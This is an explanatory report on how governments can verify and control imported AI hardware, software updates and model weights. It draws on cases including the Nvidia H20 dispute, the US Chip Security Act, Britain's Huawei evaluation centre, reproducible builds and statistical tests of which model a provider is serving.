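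Running the verifier locally also helps keep the system in service. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways attestation can fail. If a ministry's software does not start until the manufacturer's online service has approved the chip, the manufacturer can stop the software by withdrawing the service. Attestation can protect the supplier from the buyer too. In one use described in RFC 9334, a manufacturer releases the key to an encrypted model only to a device that passes attestation, so the customer can run the model without seeing its weights.

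### What a customer can check on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia introduced attestation for its AI processors with the H100, as part of confidential computing, which runs programs in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Attestation is most useful to a ministry that rents machines, because the attestation report gives it evidence that its work is running in the protected mode on a genuine Nvidia chip.

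Customers can send the chip's report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks it on Nvidia's servers, or check it on their own machines with an open-source verifier. With the local verifier, a customer can read the checking code, choose the random number and set its own rules, such as rejecting old firmware.

The local verifier lets a customer compare hashes with the approved ones independently, but Nvidia remains the endorser and the reference value provider. Nvidia signs the files that contain the approved hashes, and the certificate that identifies the chip leads back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server also lists the certificates the company has revoked. A disconnected site can store the hash files, but it will not receive new revocations until someone brings them in. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver but keeps the firmware inside the processor closed.

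In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated several confidential-computing products, and the chipmakers replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such physical attacks. This matters more when a government rents servers in a provider-run sovereign region, because the provider's employees have physical access to them. A government that houses its own servers can control who has that access.

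*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. The paper considers rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. A government buying from a foreign company usually deals with a friendlier party than a treaty rival, but its most sensitive systems may still have to withstand those states' intelligence services.

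### Open designs and outside review

Several projects try to reduce how much a buyer has to trust the manufacturer. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. It is a small block of circuitry that chip designers build into a larger processor, where it holds the device's identity and takes the first measurements. Anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. The specification also lets a machine's owner co-sign Caliptra's firmware, so the manufacturer's signature alone is not enough.

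Caliptra makes the measuring part open to inspection, which is an improvement on a secret design, but the firmware it measures can stay closed. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory built the same circuit.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list this last problem, scanning a finished chip to establish whether its layout matches the design files, as an open research challenge. They also want well-vetted open-source hardware for secure startup, confidential computing and tamper protection, and list getting it into the leading AI chips as a separate challenge. Their work draws on 18 expert interviews and, like Scher and Thiergart's, concerns treaties between states. They give untrusted suppliers as an example of the "severe security challenges" facing any check that relies on features inside the chip.

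OCP S.A.F.E., which the Open Compute Project launched in 2023, deals with the closed firmware. A manufacturer hires an approved security company to examine a device's firmware, including its source code. The company then publishes a short signed report that contains the hash of the reviewed version and any vulnerabilities that remain. A buyer can compare that hash with the one in the chip's attestation report. If they match, the chip is running firmware that an outside reviewer has examined, which is considerably better evidence than the manufacturer's signature.

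The review still has weaknesses as evidence for a foreign government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer. Reviewers mostly look for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and a deliberately disguised function is harder to find. Each review also covers only one version, so the next update needs a new review. A state could ask to send its own reviewer, but the manufacturer would have to agree, and a small customer may not have enough bargaining power to secure that.

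Baker and colleagues also discuss monitoring AI chips from the outside with a network tap, a separate device that intercepts the data passing between them. A checker could then compare that data with what the operator claims the chips are doing. Owners could add taps to existing machines, and the taps need not come from the chip's manufacturer. However, Baker and colleagues still list suitable taps, and ways to analyse what they record, as unsolved problems.

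### Weaknesses in the cryptography

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a digital signature. Anyone who could forge a chipmaker's signature could certify a key of their own, get malicious firmware accepted, or issue false lists of approved hashes.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers.

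A foreign buyer therefore cannot know whether its chips rely on one of the affected algorithms. The US government may know, since both companies informed it before the announcement. So for some time, the supplier state may understand the weaknesses of a sovereign system better than the state that owns it.

Weak cryptography is harder to replace in a chip than on a website because the chip's startup program is permanent. If that program can check only an older kind of signature, no update can make it check a newer one. Nvidia's H100 signs its attestation reports with elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the older families that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Version 2 of Caliptra adds post-quantum signatures. Before buying a chip, a government can ask which kinds of signature the startup program accepts, and a reviewer with access to the design can confirm the answer.

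### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip and to submit documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, and Washington had just agreed to let sales resume. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical findings.

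Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit, and that it was very different from optional software that the user controls. The risk of hacking is a good reason for a company not to build a kill switch, but it is not evidence about what the H20 contained.

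China could have proved that the H20 could be shut down remotely by sending one a shutdown message in front of independent witnesses. Nvidia had no equally simple way to prove that no such message existed. An attestation report would only have confirmed that the chip was running Nvidia's official firmware, which the regulator said it distrusted. Recording the chip's network traffic might have exposed regular reports to an outside server, but not a function that sends nothing until it receives a command.

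Nvidia's best evidence would probably have come from giving a laboratory that both sides trusted access to the firmware's source code. The laboratory could have built the firmware from that code and compared its hash with the hash of the firmware on chips bought in China. A match would have resolved most suspicions about that version of the firmware, but the test would not have examined the circuits, and chips of the H20's generation have about 80 billion transistors. Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its design as an unsolved research problem.

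Even a clean result would have applied only until the next firmware update. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain that a manufacturer could add automated location checks to advanced chips through a firmware update, which they expect to cost less than a million dollars to develop. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This shows how easily a manufacturer can add such a function later, though it doesn't support the accusation about the H20.

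In the weeks after the summons, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. China also wanted those companies to use domestic chips, so the advice is weak evidence that the regulator had found anything. A buyer who cannot prove that a chip is clean can still block outside messages from reaching it. This protects against a remote command even if the manufacturer's denial is false, but not against a timer already inside the chip.

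### Location checks on exported chips

The American proposals that the Chinese regulator cited have since come close to becoming law. They are meant to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China, and one of the methods uses the chip's attestation key.

A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its key. The landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology with its own landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

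The method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it reveals little about a chip in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers could route traffic indirectly to obscure the location, use fast private links to make a chip seem nearer, or take over a landmark. Scher and Thiergart see the private key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

Location checks are still useful to the exporter because the result would probably change if the chips moved to a distant country. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. Such replicas could not have signed a reply to a location check.

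The buyer learns nothing about its chips' firmware from a location check, and it already knows where the chips are. But it has to run firmware that answers a foreign company's servers and accept that a foreign government may hold the results. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is a version of the proposed Chip Security Act that Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026. It would let the US Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. The department could also require companies to report any chip whose location they could not confirm. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States.

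A government with an air-gapped system could not use the landmark method without opening a connection. Huizenga's text allows alternatives, but they also have drawbacks. One is periodic on-site inspection. Another is a regular declaration that all the chips are accounted for, under a clause that requires an American company or its subsidiary to certify that it controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal. That control would defeat the purpose of a system the state wants to run itself. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods, so a trusted ally might negotiate something less intrusive.

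Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that American officials could pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would disrupt data centres very little, because operators already replace faulty chips. Losing a few chips for some days would matter less to a ministry than a foreign government's power to demand them.

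The proposed checks would not by themselves turn anything off. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. It does not forbid manufacturers from adding such functions or limit the department's other powers. The information from the checks would provide more immediate leverage, because a failed or refused check could lead to an investigation, and the department already controls the export licences on which the buyer's next shipment depends.

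Buyers could also benefit, because the June text asks the department to consider more flexible export rules for countries that receive chips with these mechanisms. A state that has struggled to get enough processors might agree to report their location in return.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has become less rigid since its introduction. The original bill would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. Huizenga's version allowed a year and accepted inspections and declarations as alternatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

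In November, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America, he said the company's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia was already developing its own location checks.

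By 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures, and Congress was on track to pass the package within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). China's embassy in Washington had objected in July, when reports emerged that senators would add the three measures to the bill. Its spokesperson warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

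Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. A state that owned the chip, the building and the power supply would still need another country's permission to run the chip.

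## Software updates and source code inspection

Providers make most changes to a delivered system remotely, by sending new software from their servers to the buyer's own machines. Any update can make an earlier inspection out of date, so a buyer who wants to keep control after delivery has to control the updates, or at least find out what is in them.

### How an update reaches the machine

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates the source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the computer runs. A build is the whole process of turning source code into a finished product.

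The provider signs the finished binary and puts it on a distribution server. The customer's machine periodically contacts that server, downloads any new version and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the machine replaces the old version and often restarts.

The signature check stops outsiders from sending fake updates but does not restrain the provider, which holds the signing key and usually chooses when to send updates. A new version can do anything on the machine that the old one had permission to do, and an operating system has permission to do nearly everything. An update could copy files to an outside server, remove a function the customer relies on, or stop the machine from starting, so the provider does not need a separate kill switch to disable the system.

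Hackers who break into the provider gain the same power. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, inserted a backdoor into the build process of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software. SolarWinds signed the altered program without noticing, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments. Mistakes can also do great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

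### A test on two buses in Oslo

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, is one of the few public buyers to have published a test of a manufacturer's remote access. Its October 2025 statement, *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, describes tests inside a mountain on a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter chose the site to block outside signals, according to Newsday. It wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the manufacturers could access the controls.

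The cameras had no internet connection, and the VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Yutong could directly access each of its buses for updates and diagnostics over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop a bus or make it unusable.

Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off. Ruter's statement supports the claim that Yutong could do this, but contains no accusation that it has. The comparison between the two makers is weaker evidence, because the Yutong bus was new and the VDL bus was three years old, and a new VDL bus might also accept remote updates. Specialists also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, which have since been fixed.

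Yutong complained that Ruter had communicated with it only on request and very hesitantly, according to *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'* in the trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis. The complaint concerns Ruter's conduct and does not contradict the finding. Ruter had about 300 Yutong buses, and large operators in Denmark and Britain announced their own investigations.

Ruter could easily isolate the Yutong bus's critical systems because the bus had a single connection to the outside and its systems were barely integrated with one another. Ruter is building locally controlled firewalls and a mechanism that delays incoming signals, so that staff can examine an update before it reaches the bus. It expects buses to become harder to secure as they gain driver-support systems and their parts become more integrated. An AI data centre is already more complicated, since its servers, network equipment,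 processors and software may all receive updates from different companies.

### Delaying or refusing updates

Many organisations stage updates by installing them on a few test machines and watching for some days before releasing them to the rest. A customer can also pin a version, keeping it until they choose to move on, or refuse a particular update. At an air-gapped site, staff have to bring in each update themselves, so no update is installed without their decision.

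Staging, which means trying an update on test machines before installing it everywhere, works well against faults that appear quickly, provided that the customer's settings cover every kind of update. In 2024, some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to stay a version behind, but a faulty update crashed their computers anyway because the setting applied to the program and not to the data files it loads. Staging is weak against a hidden function that waits for a date or a command, because the test machines would behave normally throughout the trial.

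Delaying an update leaves the customer exposed to known flaws. Once a provider releases a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed the fix. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware exploited a serious Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. For most ministries, attacks of this kind are more likely than sabotage by the provider, so refusing updates for long is rarely wise.

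A delay is most useful if the buyer can examine the update in the meantime. Specialists need a long time to work out what a large binary does, and having the source code makes this much easier. Britain has made the longest public attempt to check foreign equipment in this way.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The government wanted to limit the risk from equipment that Huawei, a Chinese company, already supplied to BT, which manages much of Britain's telecoms network. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013). The staff worked for Huawei but needed the same British security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

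Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this arrangement in 2013. It called the centre "self-policing" (Information Age, *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit*) and thought it unlikely to provide enough assurance. The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the centre's staff, or at least wanted stronger oversight, according to the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013).

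The government chose stronger oversight, and in 2014 it created an Oversight Board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, chairs the board, and a senior Huawei executive is the deputy chair. GCHQ led the appointment of the evaluation centre's senior managers. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to audit the evaluation centre's independence every year, and they found only minor lapses.

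Huawei's funding of the centre does not seem to have softened its findings. The centre reported hundreds of vulnerabilities a year, and Huawei's representatives on the board agreed to every critical report from 2018 to 2021. Since 2012 the centre had sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while the operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

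Huawei had more influence through the material it supplied. Its headquarters had been sending the centre only the source code for features that British operators had bought. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre appears to have had the full code only since 2017, seven years after it opened. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's choice of which products the centre examined.

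The table gives the main results from four annual reports. A matching build is one in which the inspected source code produced the program that Huawei distributed.

| Report | Year covered | Products evaluated | Matching builds | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | 1, with 3 more unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
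| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | 8 | Particular faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. It carried out fewer evaluations in 2020 because staff could do their core work only inside their secure building, and the pandemic limited how many could be there.

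### Matching the code to the installed program

An inspector can learn about an installed program from source code only if that code produced the program. To check this, the centre tried to build Huawei's products from the code it held and compare the results with the versions Huawei distributed. The board calls a match "binary equivalence", and it allows small differences that the inspectors can explain.

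Huawei's build process made it very difficult to check that the source code inspected matched the software Huawei shipped. The *Annual Report 2019* of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board describes build machines that still contained source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Many of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different output from the same source code. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of the environments in which Huawei had built its products.

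By July 2018 Huawei and the centre had achieved a repeatable build for one of the four products they had worked on, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The NCSC and the centre then agreed that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch. A year later the centre had verified eight builds, but Huawei had produced them as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. Huawei promised matching builds for all the network products it sold to British operators from December 2020.

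A match shows that the inspectors have read the right code, but not that the code is good. Huawei's code was often poor. In one version of its 4G base station software, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial ones. The next version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some from 2006. Huawei's programmers had also redefined some functions with "safe" in their names to run unsafe code, so an inspector who trusted the names would have thought the program safer than it was.

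In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off other security checks. The centre also had to repeat much of its work for each customer, because Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the patches that distinguished them were extremely large.

Remote updates could not fix everything. Many Huawei circuit boards ran an old operating system due to leave normal support in 2020, and replacing it often meant sending someone to the site. The first replacements came eighteen months after the NCSC discovered the problem. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. By then, 23% had reached the end of their supported life and 25% still needed fixing.

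### What "limited assurance" meant

In its *2016 Annual Report*, the Oversight Board told the government that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it offered only limited assurance. According to the 2019 report, the board doubted that the centre and the operators could manage the risks over the long term if Huawei kept building software in the same way, but it was not judging the networks' current security. Even the limited assurance depended on the centre's detailed knowledge of existing products, which might not apply to new ones.

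The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and presented the 2019 report as confirmation that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019).

The report does not support such a strong claim. The NCSC gave its opinion on the flaws that the centre had found, when the centre could not be sure that it had examined the code running in British networks. The opinion still carries weight, because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and may have had other evidence. But a skilled saboteur would try to make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake, and the NCSC noted that many kinds of attacker could exploit the flaws.

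American sanctions then made the centre's work much harder. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The centre, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, was soon listed too and had trouble obtaining testing equipment. In November 2020 it moved to a new company that was not listed. Huawei had meanwhile begun to replace American components, so the inspectors had unfamiliar hardware to examine.

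The United States tightened its export rules again in May 2020. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. In July the British government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027. Britain and Huawei had both continued to support the inspections, but the US rules made the results less useful.

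### Reproducible builds and the compiler problem

Many open-source projects design their builds to be reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same binary. This takes care because ordinary builds pick up accidental details such as the time, the order of files on the disk or the name of a folder. Two builds made a minute apart may contain different timestamps and so have completely different hashes, even if the programs behave identically. Developers of Debian, a free operating system that runs on many servers, have worked since 2013 to remove such details from its thousands of packages.

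If a program's build is reproducible, anyone with the source code can build the program and compare its hash with that of the published version. A government could ask two universities and an ally to do this separately, and an attacker would have to compromise all of them to hide a change. This comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the intruders altered the program during the build and left the company's stored source code clean. If the source code is not public, only people who receive it from the provider can make the comparison.

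Reproducible builds still rely on the compiler. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The compiler also recognises its own source code and adds the same hidden behaviour to each new copy of itself. The source code of both programs can then be clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor. Independent builders who all used this compiler would get matching hashes and the same backdoor.

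*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a practical test for malicious code hidden in a compiler. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second, trusted compiler.

1. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with the trusted compiler. This produces a new compiler. It should behave as the source code describes, although its binary will differ from the suspect one because the trusted compiler generates instructions in its own way.
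2. The tester uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler's binary.

Suppose the suspect compiler faithfully implements its source code and its makers used it to build itself. The new compiler implements the same source code, so both should produce the same output from any given input, and the second step should reproduce the suspect binary exactly. If it does, the source code accurately represents the binary, and an inspector can rely on reading it. A mismatch may come from a backdoor or a harmless difference in the build, so it needs further investigation.

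The trusted compiler can have ordinary faults, as long as it does not contain the same hidden behaviour as the compiler being tested. A tester can make this overlap very unlikely by choosing a trusted compiler from an unrelated source. Wheeler demonstrated the method and later applied it to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. But the method needs tools that always produce the same output from the same input, and some of Huawei's tools did not. It also cannot detect a well-disguised backdoor in the source code, or one in the underlying processor or firmware.

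### Visits to the supplier

A small state probably could not persuade a supplier to pay for a centre like Britain's. Some companies instead offer transparency centres, which are secure rooms where officials can read the company's source code. Microsoft has let governments inspect its code since 2003 and opened a centre in Brussels in 2015. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first in Zurich in 2018. Kaspersky also lets visitors inspect its updates, rebuild its software and compare the result with the released version.

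The rebuild is the most valuable part of such an offer, because visitors who only read code on the company's screen cannot tell whether their ministry runs the same code. The main limitation is time, since a visit may last a few days. Britain's centre had nearly 40 full-time specialists and copies of the operators' networks, and it still needed years to establish which code its staff were reading. A visit is better suited to narrow questions, such as how a product handles encryption keys, than to ruling out a backdoor.

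Kaspersky's openness did not protect it when other governments lost trust in Russia's government. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against using the company's products. The United States banned their sale in 2024. Both governments feared that Russia could force Kaspersky to misuse its access to customers' computers. Antivirus software needs very extensive access and frequent updates, so this fear would have been just as reasonable if inspectors had found nothing wrong with the current code.

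### Systems that change every few weeks

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, and a buyer can use the same checks on its drivers, management programs and applications. Keeping up with updates is harder. The NCSC aimed for the British centre to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least every two years, while Anthropic added a new filter to Claude Fable 5 within 22 days of its launch. If a supplier updated each of ten components once a month, inspectors would have 120 releases a year to check, almost three times the number of products the centre evaluated in its busiest year.

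Examining only the changes would take much less work if the supplier gives all customers the same version, records every change, keeps patches small and delivers builds that inspectors can reproduce. Huawei failed on most of these points, and the British government spent years asking for improvements to equipment that was already in use. A buyer is more likely to get such improvements if it makes them conditions of the purchase.

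AI models can also do some of the inspection, since they can now find vulnerabilities in code. A government could run an open-weight model on its own machines to keep the supplier's code on site. This would have greatly reduced the amount of code the British inspectors had to read, but they would still have lacked the source code that Huawei had left out.

A ministry that only rents access to an AI service cannot delay, refuse or inspect updates unless its contract allows it to. Even a ministry with its own copy of the whole system cannot use the usual binary equivalence check on the model, which compiles the inspected source code and compares the result with the software supplied. The model's weights come from training, and there is no readable source code from which to rebuild them cheaply.

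## Who holds the model weights, and which model is running

A buyer's control over a model depends largely on who holds the weights, because the buyer cannot rebuild them from source code. A ministry with its own readable copy can keep running the same model for as long as it has suitable machines, but one that sends its questions to a provider's servers may not know which model it is using.

### Four ways to supply a model

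| Arrangement | Who can run it | Who can copy it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps the weights | Provider, for the buyer | Provider | Provider, possibly without notice | Provider, at any time | Answers |
| Sealed copy on the buyer's site | Buyer, while the hardware can unlock the file | Buyer, in encrypted form only | Provider, by supplying a new version | Provider, if the key or licence needs renewal | Answers |
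| Readable copy under licence | Buyer | Buyer, within the licence | Buyer, within the licence | Provider can end the licence but cannot reach the file | Weights and answers |
| Published weights | Anyone with the machines | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody can recall existing copies | Weights and answers |

Most governments that use a leading American model leave the weights with the provider. Estonia, for example, arranged with OpenAI in 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT to its secondary schools. A provider's general-purpose settings may not suit a public body. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to arrange suitable access.

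With a sealed copy, the weights arrive encrypted, and the protected hardware unlocks them only after the machine passes attestation. Google offers its Gemini models this way on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, and in 2025 it named Singapore's government technology agency as an early customer. Sealing lets a company place a very expensive model in someone else's building with less risk of theft. The buyer's main concern should be how the key works. Google cannot send a shutdown command to an air-gapped site, but an expiring key or licence would stop the model without one. A buyer can ask how long the system runs without renewal, and then test the answer.

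A provider that hands over a readable copy must trust the customer, since one dishonest employee could leak the file. Mistral licenses some of its models for customers to run on their own machines. In late 2025, the French armed forces ministry agreed to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This is probably the nearest public example, though Mistral is a domestic supplier for France. The buyer could technically alter the file at will, but the licence determines what it may do with it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) points out that the Pentagon needs to be able to have its military AI systems modified and upgraded, and describes the Pentagon's strategy for acquiring the necessary intellectual property rights as conflicted.

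France also uses published weights. Its digital agency, DINUM, built Albert, a set of tools for civil servants, on models from Meta and Mistral that it hosts itself. Published weights can still come with conditions. Meta's standard terms for Llama prohibit military use, and the company had to make an exception for American defence agencies in 2024. A state that breaks such terms risks a lawsuit, but its copy of the model keeps running.

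### The capability gap

The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers do not publish the weights, so a state that insists on holding a readable copy usually has to accept a weaker model.

Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government assessment from July 2026 that compared Kimi K3's cybersecurity capabilities with those of leading closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

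The assessors switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them. Open models are also improving. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test overall, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the remaining gap with closed models on cyber tasks as real but narrowing.

This kind of gap matters little for translating letters or summarising case files. A government can therefore use models whose weights it holds for most of its work and rent a closed model where the gap matters, as in network defence, as long as its staff can also use another model.

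### Checking a model without the file

A buyer with the readable file can identify the model by comparing hashes, but this works only for exact copies. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory, and this changes the hash even when the operator has done nothing wrong. A buyer can avoid this ambiguity by checking the original file and then doing the quantising itself. It also needs to confirm that its servers load the file it checked.

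A buyer without the weights has to judge which model is running from its answers. A single answer proves little, because models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester collects many answers from a reference copy and many from the provider's service, using the same prompts and settings. A two-sample test then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

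The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues had most success with a simple one, which counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model produces one at a time. The test statistic, an estimate of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

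Suppose the reference copy answers a prompt with "the red car" and "the red bus", and the provider's service answers "a red car" and "a blue car". The two reference answers match each other in two word positions, and so do the provider's two answers. The four pairs that take one answer from each group match in two, one, one and zero positions, which averages one. So D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both groups came from the same model, D would be zero on average.

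Four answers are far too few to draw a conclusion, since D can be well above zero by luck. To measure how large it gets that way, the tester can pool all the answers, then randomly split them into two groups and recalculate D hundreds of times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it on five models from Meta and Mistral, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise the output). It was much weaker at detecting the mildest of these changes, the one between full-precision and half-precision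 weights.

The test also detected fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on new examples. It detected changes to a small Llama model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It could detect fine-tuning even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. This is encouraging for a buyer, because a provider that retrains a model for one purpose may leave traces in unrelated answers. The test also detected nearly every substitution of one model for another, although its detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

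In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services from nine companies, which offered four Llama models. Eleven services did not match the weights that Meta had published. All the Perplexity services they tested failed, as did some of Amazon's. One of Perplexity's was about as far from the genuine Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the result.

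A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. Some of the companies may have been saving money, and others may have set up the model incorrectly. Only two of the nine had disclosed any changes that would affect the answers.

### Newer tests and their limits

Later methods get more information from the reference copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues from the same year. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy also gives the probability of every next token, so the tester can see how highly that copy would have ranked the tokens the provider's model chose. The ranks should be spread evenly over the range that chance allows if the two models are the same, but they tend to bunch together if the provider runs a different one.

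*DiFR* itself uses the seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. A tester that knows the seed can repeat the provider's choices on its own copy of the model and compare the tokens directly, allowing for some mismatches caused by small rounding differences between machines. Comparing tokens this way gives the provider much less room to deviate, because its answers have to match a particular sequence of choices, not just look typical of the model. The method works only if the provider shares or accepts a seed.

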